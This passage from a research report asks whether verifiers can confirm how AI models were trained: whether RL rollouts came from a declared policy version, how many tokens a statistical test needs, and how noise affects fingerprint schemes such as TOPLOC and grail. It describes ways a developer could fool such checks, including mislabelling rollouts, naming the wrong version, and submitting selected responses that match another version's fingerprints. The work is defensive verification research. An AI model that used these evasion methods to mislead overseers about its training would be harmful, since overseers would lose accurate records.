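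Checking the updates still makes it harder to hide borrowed data. If the final weights have to follow from the declared batches, the developer can't leave the borrowed answers out of the transcript and has to commit to their exact text, which a verifier can examine later. Witnesses also hashes every short stretch of tokens in a batch, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the training data. If the company that ran the larger model had kept its logs, a verifier could search the declared rollouts for that model's answers.

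### Which rules depend on the source

How much information the verifier needs about the source depends on the rule it enforces. The table matches several simplified examples of possible requirements to the same-run, bounded-lag and exact-version claims distinguished earlier. These matches are inferences.

| Requirement | What a developer might misrepresent | What the verifier needs to establish about the source |
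|---|---|---|
| Limit on the share of reinforcement learning | The model's own rollouts, labelled as outside data | Whether any version from the run generated the data |
| Ban on training an agent on its own interactions | The agent's work, labelled as human demonstrations | Whether any version of the agent generated the data |
| Limit on all computation, including generation | Rollouts from a larger model, or rollouts left out of the record | That a model of the declared size generated every rollout, and that none are missing |
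| Limit on policy lag | Old rollouts, labelled as recent | That the source is one of the permitted versions |
| Reproducing the updates from stored batches | Undeclared batches or changes to the weights | Nothing |
| Reproducing the whole run, including its rollouts | Altered or hand-picked rollouts | The exact version behind every token |

A limit on the share of reinforcement learning gives a developer a reason to under-report it, so proof that the declared rollouts are genuine would be of limited use. The verifier needs to examine the batches that the developer has labelled as something else, such as purchased solutions. It only has to settle whether they came from the same run, because they would count towards the limit whether version 300 or version 900 of the model wrote them.

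A rule could require the developer to publish a hash of all outside data before training starts. Later versions of the model could not have generated that data, but version 0 or a model from an earlier run could have, so the rule would have to specify whether their output counts. The starting model can also matter. Jaghouar and colleagues began with QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, so a transcript that started with their first update would omit that earlier training.

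A regulator could define reinforcement learning by its update formula, which re-execution can confirm, instead of by the source of the data. Passing off successful rollouts as purchased solutions, as described earlier, would get around this definition too, because ordinary supervised training moves the policy in the direction ∇log π(a|x), and the V-trace formula gives the same direction whenever ρ · A is 1.

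**A ban on an agent's own interactions.** The verifier again needs to know only whether any version of the agent generated the data. A few mislabelled batches would rarely matter under a 30 per cent limit, but a single batch violates a ban, and random checks are poor at finding rare violations. The text may help, because tool calls and error messages show that someone or something was acting in an environment, but the verifier would still have to work out whether it was a person, another model or the agent itself. The rule would also have to cover close copies. Otherwise, a developer could slightly fine-tune the agent, collect the copy's interactions and train the original on them.

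**A limit on all computation.** If all the models in a run are the same size, a same-run claim is precise enough to estimate the computation used for a rollout, because every version of, say, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about the same computation per token. If a model ten times as large had secretly generated the rollouts, they would have taken about ten times the estimated computation. Making sure that no rollouts are missing is harder. The learner in INTELLECT-2 accounted for only about 18 per cent of the combined computation of the actors and the learner, so a verifier who checked only the learner would miss most of it.

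The update claim is enough to reproduce a run from the starting weights to the final weights using the stored batches. Checking it would also answer some practical questions, such as whether the declared data contained a forbidden subject. To generate the rollouts again, the verifier needs the exact weight version used for every token and the rest of the actors' records.

The exact version also matters if the verifier is checking whether the developer followed its declared algorithm. With V-trace or AReaL's objective, correct importance ratios depend on the probabilities under the version that generated the tokens. A developer that attributed a rollout to the wrong version might satisfy a limit on reinforcement learning and still use the wrong ratios. With INTELLECT-2's rule or one-step Q-learning, the same mistake would not change the update.

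## Can a verifier tell one policy version from the next?

A verifier can easily tell two sets of archived weights apart, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Judging which of two neighbouring versions generated a rollout is much harder. If a verifier can't do that, a record that names version 5 instead of version 6 will pass every test of the text itself, and only logs, early commitments or network taps could expose the error. Nobody seems to have published error rates for this task, so the answer has to rely on related measurements.

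### How much the weights change

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO on mathematical problems and compared the weights after every update. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama with 3 billion and Gemma with 4 billion. Each run had 400 updates, and they used four random seeds. On average, one update left about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, as mentioned earlier. The unchanged share was still above 98 per cent for versions eight updates apart and above 97 per cent for versions 32 apart.

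About 99 per cent of those weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but rounding erased most of the resulting changes, as in the earlier example of a weight of 0.75. At the learning rate of 0.000003 used in these runs, the rounded value of a more typical weight of 0.01 changes only after about 13 updates in the same direction. Only weights smaller than about 0.0008 are likely to change in a single update, and they made up between 2 and 5 per cent of the total.

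Eight updates together changed less than 2 per cent of the weights. If each had changed a different 1 per cent, the total would have been about 8 per cent, so many of the changes must have affected the same weights or reversed earlier ones.

These counts suggest that neighbouring versions are very similar, but they do not measure behaviour. For a small update, the change in a token's log-probability (the natural logarithm of its probability) is approximately

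Σ g_i · Δw_i,

where Δw_i is the change in weight i and g_i is how strongly the log-probability responds to that weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, 1 per cent is 70 million. Suppose each of those changes shifts the log-probability by one billionth. If the shifts go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is about 0.000008. If they all go the same way, the total is 0.07, enough to raise a probability from 0.30 to 0.32. Training chooses the direction of the changes to make certain tokens more or less likely, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

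Two experiments show that changing a small share of a model's weights can matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) set about 0.1 per cent of a model's weights to zero and could usually detect the change from the probabilities of a single output token. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, 2026) trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on rollouts from 14 Macs, which used weights rounded to eight bits. The median new version changed 0.55 per cent of the eight-bit weights, and over 100 versions accuracy on unseen questions rose from 29 to 63 per cent. The changes added up, but this does not show that a verifier could detect any one of them.

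### How many tokens a test needs

Suppose the record names version A, and the verifier is trying to rule out version B. For each recorded token, the verifier computes ln(p_A/p_B), where p_A and p_B are the token's probabilities under the two versions, and adds up the results. A token with a probability of 0.30 under A and 0.29 under B adds 0.034 to the total, while a token that is more probable under B lowers it.

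If A generated the text, the average contribution at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the versions:

KL(A‖B) = Σ p_A(x) · ln[p_A(x) / p_B(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. The divergence is zero if the versions give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart.

The verifier also needs to know how large the total must be. If B generated the text, the ratio of the text's probabilities under A and B has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. For an error level a, the verifier can therefore keep adding tokens until the total reaches ln(1/a). If A did generate the text, this takes on average about

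n ≈ ln(1/a) / KL

tokens, where KL is the average divergence per token. With a = 0.001 and a KL of 0.0001, the verifier needs about 69,000 tokens, or 17 rollouts of 4,000 tokens.

The KL value here is illustrative, not measured. It is about right if every token were a choice between two equally likely words and the update changed their probabilities to 50.7 and 49.3 per cent. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the KL value.

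| Average KL per token | Tokens needed for a = 0.001 | Rollouts of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 690,000 | 173 |
| 0.0001 | 69,000 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 690 | Less than 1 |

At a KL of 0.0001, a verifier with a single rollout would pick the right version only about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With only a 300-token segment, such as the first part of actor B's response in the earlier timeline, it would be right 55 per cent of the time.

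The formula gives the average sample size for a verifier who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A verifier who must fix the sample in advance, and who also wants at most a one-in-1,000 chance of rejecting an honest record, would need about 191,000 tokens, or 48 rollouts. Considering four alternative versions instead of one adds less, raising the threshold from ln 1,000 to ln 4,000, or by about 20 per cent.

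Versions further apart are easier to distinguish. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the log-probabilities. Eight updates therefore produce 64 times the divergence of one if they all push the policy the same way, and about eight times if they push it in unrelated directions. If one update produces a divergence of 0.0001, the verifier would need between 1,100 and 8,600 tokens to distinguish versions eight updates apart. Xu and colleagues found that successive updates were almost at right angles in synchronous training but became more alike before a collapse, so the number of tokens needed may vary within a run.

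The learning rate matters just as much. INTELLECT-2 used 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate in the weight comparison. Other things being equal, the KL divergence between versions one update apart would be about 100 times smaller, and the verifier would need 6.9 million tokens to tell them apart. That is about 1,700 rollouts, fewer than the 4,096 in a single step of that run, so the verifier could still distinguish the versions by testing a whole batch. The difference between versions may also grow during training. Jaghouar and colleagues found that the share of clipped tokens rose steadily in their 32-billion-parameter models, which they link to growing differences between consecutive updates.

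A few false rollouts could still go unnoticed, because the combined total would strongly favour A even if one rollout in 20 came from B.

### When numerical noise hides the difference

The calculation so far assumes that the verifier can compute the exact probabilities the actor sampled from. Recomputing the unstable probabilities in INTELLECT-2 gave the learner better values for its update, but the actors had still sampled their tokens from the unstable ones. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say how large the errors were.

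To separate such errors from policy lag, Miahi kept the weights fixed and had the actor's and learner's software compute probabilities for the same tokens. He tested about 3.2 million tokens in each of two arrangements. With both programs running in bfloat16 on one data-centre GPU, the ratio of the two probabilities fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 for 3.1 per cent of tokens. With eight-bit weights on Macs, the figure was 6.5 per cent. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.1 in the log-probability, but the real distribution has more extreme values.

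At a KL divergence of 0.0001, the log-probabilities under the two versions typically differ by √(2 · KL), or about 0.014. Numerical noise of 0.1 is about seven times as large, so it would hide the difference on a single token.

Averaging helps if the errors are independent from token to token. Let s be the spread of the noise in the verifier's calculated difference between the two versions. For a fixed sample and error rates of one in 1,000, the number of tokens becomes

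n ≈ 9.55 · (2 · KL + s²) / KL².

With a KL of 0.0001, noise of 0.014 doubles the number of tokens needed to about 380,000, and noise of 0.1 raises it to 9.7 million. A verifier can keep the noise small by scoring both versions with the same software on the same hardware, so that many of the errors cancel.

Averaging does not help if the error always goes in the same direction. If the actor actually sampled from a distribution Q, the average contribution of a token is KL(Q‖B) − KL(Q‖A). If compression or a software fault has moved Q closer to B than to A, more tokens will strengthen the verifier's evidence for the wrong version. A verifier re-scoring rollouts from the Macs would therefore need the same eight-bit weights, not the learner's bfloat16 copy.

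Miahi's run also gives some indication of how much real policy versions differ. He used a filter that ignored some tokens whose probabilities under the actor and the learner differed by more than 0.2. With fixed weights, at most 0.08 per cent of tokens differed by that much. During training, when rollouts were typically about eight updates old, the filter removed about 0.3 per cent. Policy lag may explain much of the increase, although the model had also changed since the test with fixed weights.

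The test can be far more sensitive if the actor also recorded the probability of each token, because the verifier can compare those numbers directly with the values under A and B. With independent noise of 0.1 and a KL of 0.0001, about 1,900 tokens would be enough. But this comparison mainly catches honest mistakes, because a dishonest developer can enter version A's probabilities instead.

A check that uses a fixed sampling seed is harder to evade. In the two-word example, A and B would choose different words from the same seed at about 0.7 per cent of positions. If the generation software always gave the same result, the verifier could rule out the wrong version at the first such position, after about 140 tokens on average. But in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, up to 2 per cent of tokens in honest runs did not match, which is more than the difference between A and B. Making the software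 reproducible could therefore help a verifier more than collecting thousands of extra rollouts.

### What the fingerprints would accept

Both working fingerprint schemes allow for differences between machines running the same model. TOPLOC limits the number of mismatched exponents and, where the exponents agree, accepts an average mantissa difference of up to 10 steps. A bfloat16 mantissa has 128 steps, each worth 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the number, so 10 steps is 4 to 8 per cent. The average difference between machines running the same model reached 6.3 steps. If a neighbouring policy version changed the largest hidden-state values by only 1 or 2 per cent, its fingerprint would probably pass.

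In preliminary experiments, Ong and colleagues found that TOPLOC separated models running in eight-bit and bfloat16 formats by only a small margin. They think it might tell them apart reliably only when the generator and verifier use the same hardware set-up and attention software. A single policy update could be even harder to detect, because it typically leaves about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, whereas rounding to eight bits changes nearly all of them, by up to about 6 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because rounding errors partly cancel out, while an update changes weights in a coordinated way.

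In the grail proof, moving one number to the next bucket has about a 40 per cent chance of changing the sketch by no more than 50, the basic tolerance. A neighbouring version that moved one number at every position would pass all 16 checks less than once in a million attempts. If it moved one number at only one position in ten, it would pass about 37 per cent of the time. How well the proof detects an old version therefore depends on how often an update moves a number to another bucket, which nobody seems to have reported.

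Templar Research also require the contributor's reported log-probabilities to match those of the correct checkpoint, but do not state the tolerance. A tolerance wide enough for noise of 0.1 would accept a difference of 0.014 on any single token. They plan to allow a controlled amount of off-policy variation in their test of token probabilities. This would suit a developer who wants useful training data, but make the test worse at identifying versions.

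### Tests on small changes to a model

The published tests of TOPLOC and grail don't compare neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. Ong and colleagues varied the model, the prompt and the precision, and the cheating that Templar Research describe involved smaller models or edited responses. Miahi and Belilovsky claim that grail excludes outdated checkpoints, but they report no test of this. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized or malicious versions, but that claim doesn't cover a policy that is only outdated.

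The closest test, by Chauvin and colleagues, is meant to let customers of an online model detect unannounced changes. It sends the prompt "x" and requests a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It does this ten times before and ten times after a possible change, averages each token's log-probability within each group, and measures how far the averages differ. It then shuffles the 20 responses between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

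They tested it on five models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. To create realistic noise, they batched the test prompts with unrelated ones. They report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across all the variants, a changed model produced a larger difference than an unchanged one in about 91.5 per cent of comparisons. Changes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, were harder to detect.

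This is good evidence that averaging can reveal a one-step change despite noise. But Chauvin and colleagues could ask the model the same question as often as they liked, whereas a verifier has only one recorded sample of each rollout. They also used ordinary fine-tuning, which typically has a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning. Their method detects that a model has changed, while a verifier needs to identify which of several known versions generated a text.

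### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would need no new technology. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Train several models with reinforcement learning and save every version exactly as the actors would load it.
2. Generate rollouts with each version on prompts not used in training. The actors should record seeds, token probabilities and fingerprints, and run on busy machines that differ from the verifier's.
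3. Compare each rollout with its true version and with other versions from the same run, using each of the methods above.
4. Count how often each method chooses the wrong version.

Four things should vary:

| Factor | Suggested values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between versions | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates | Find the smallest difference each method can detect; grail's checkpoints are up to 8 updates apart |
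| Model size | 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | The weight comparison stopped at 7 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003, 0.000001 and 0.000003 | Match INTELLECT-2, the later grail runs and the weight comparison |
| Tokens available | 300, 4,000, 64,000 and 256,000 | Represent a segment, one rollout, 16 rollouts and 64 rollouts |

The researchers should also calculate the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, which would replace the illustrative 0.0001 with a measured value. They should set each method's thresholds on one training run and measure its error rates on another. Measuring very low error rates would take the most work. If a method made no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about one in 1,000. At 64,000 tokens per trial, this would require 192 million tokens for each combination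 of settings.

Suppose the methods could distinguish versions eight updates apart with 4,000 tokens, but not versions one update apart, even with 256,000. A verifier could then use the rollouts to check that lag stayed within a rough limit, but would need logs and early commitments to establish the exact version.

A further round should include deliberate deception. The researchers could generate text with version 4, label it as version 5's and record version 5's probabilities and hidden-state fingerprints for it. They could also generate many responses with version 4 and submit only those most probable under version 5. A method that separates honest rollouts by version almost perfectly might fail on responses selected this way.
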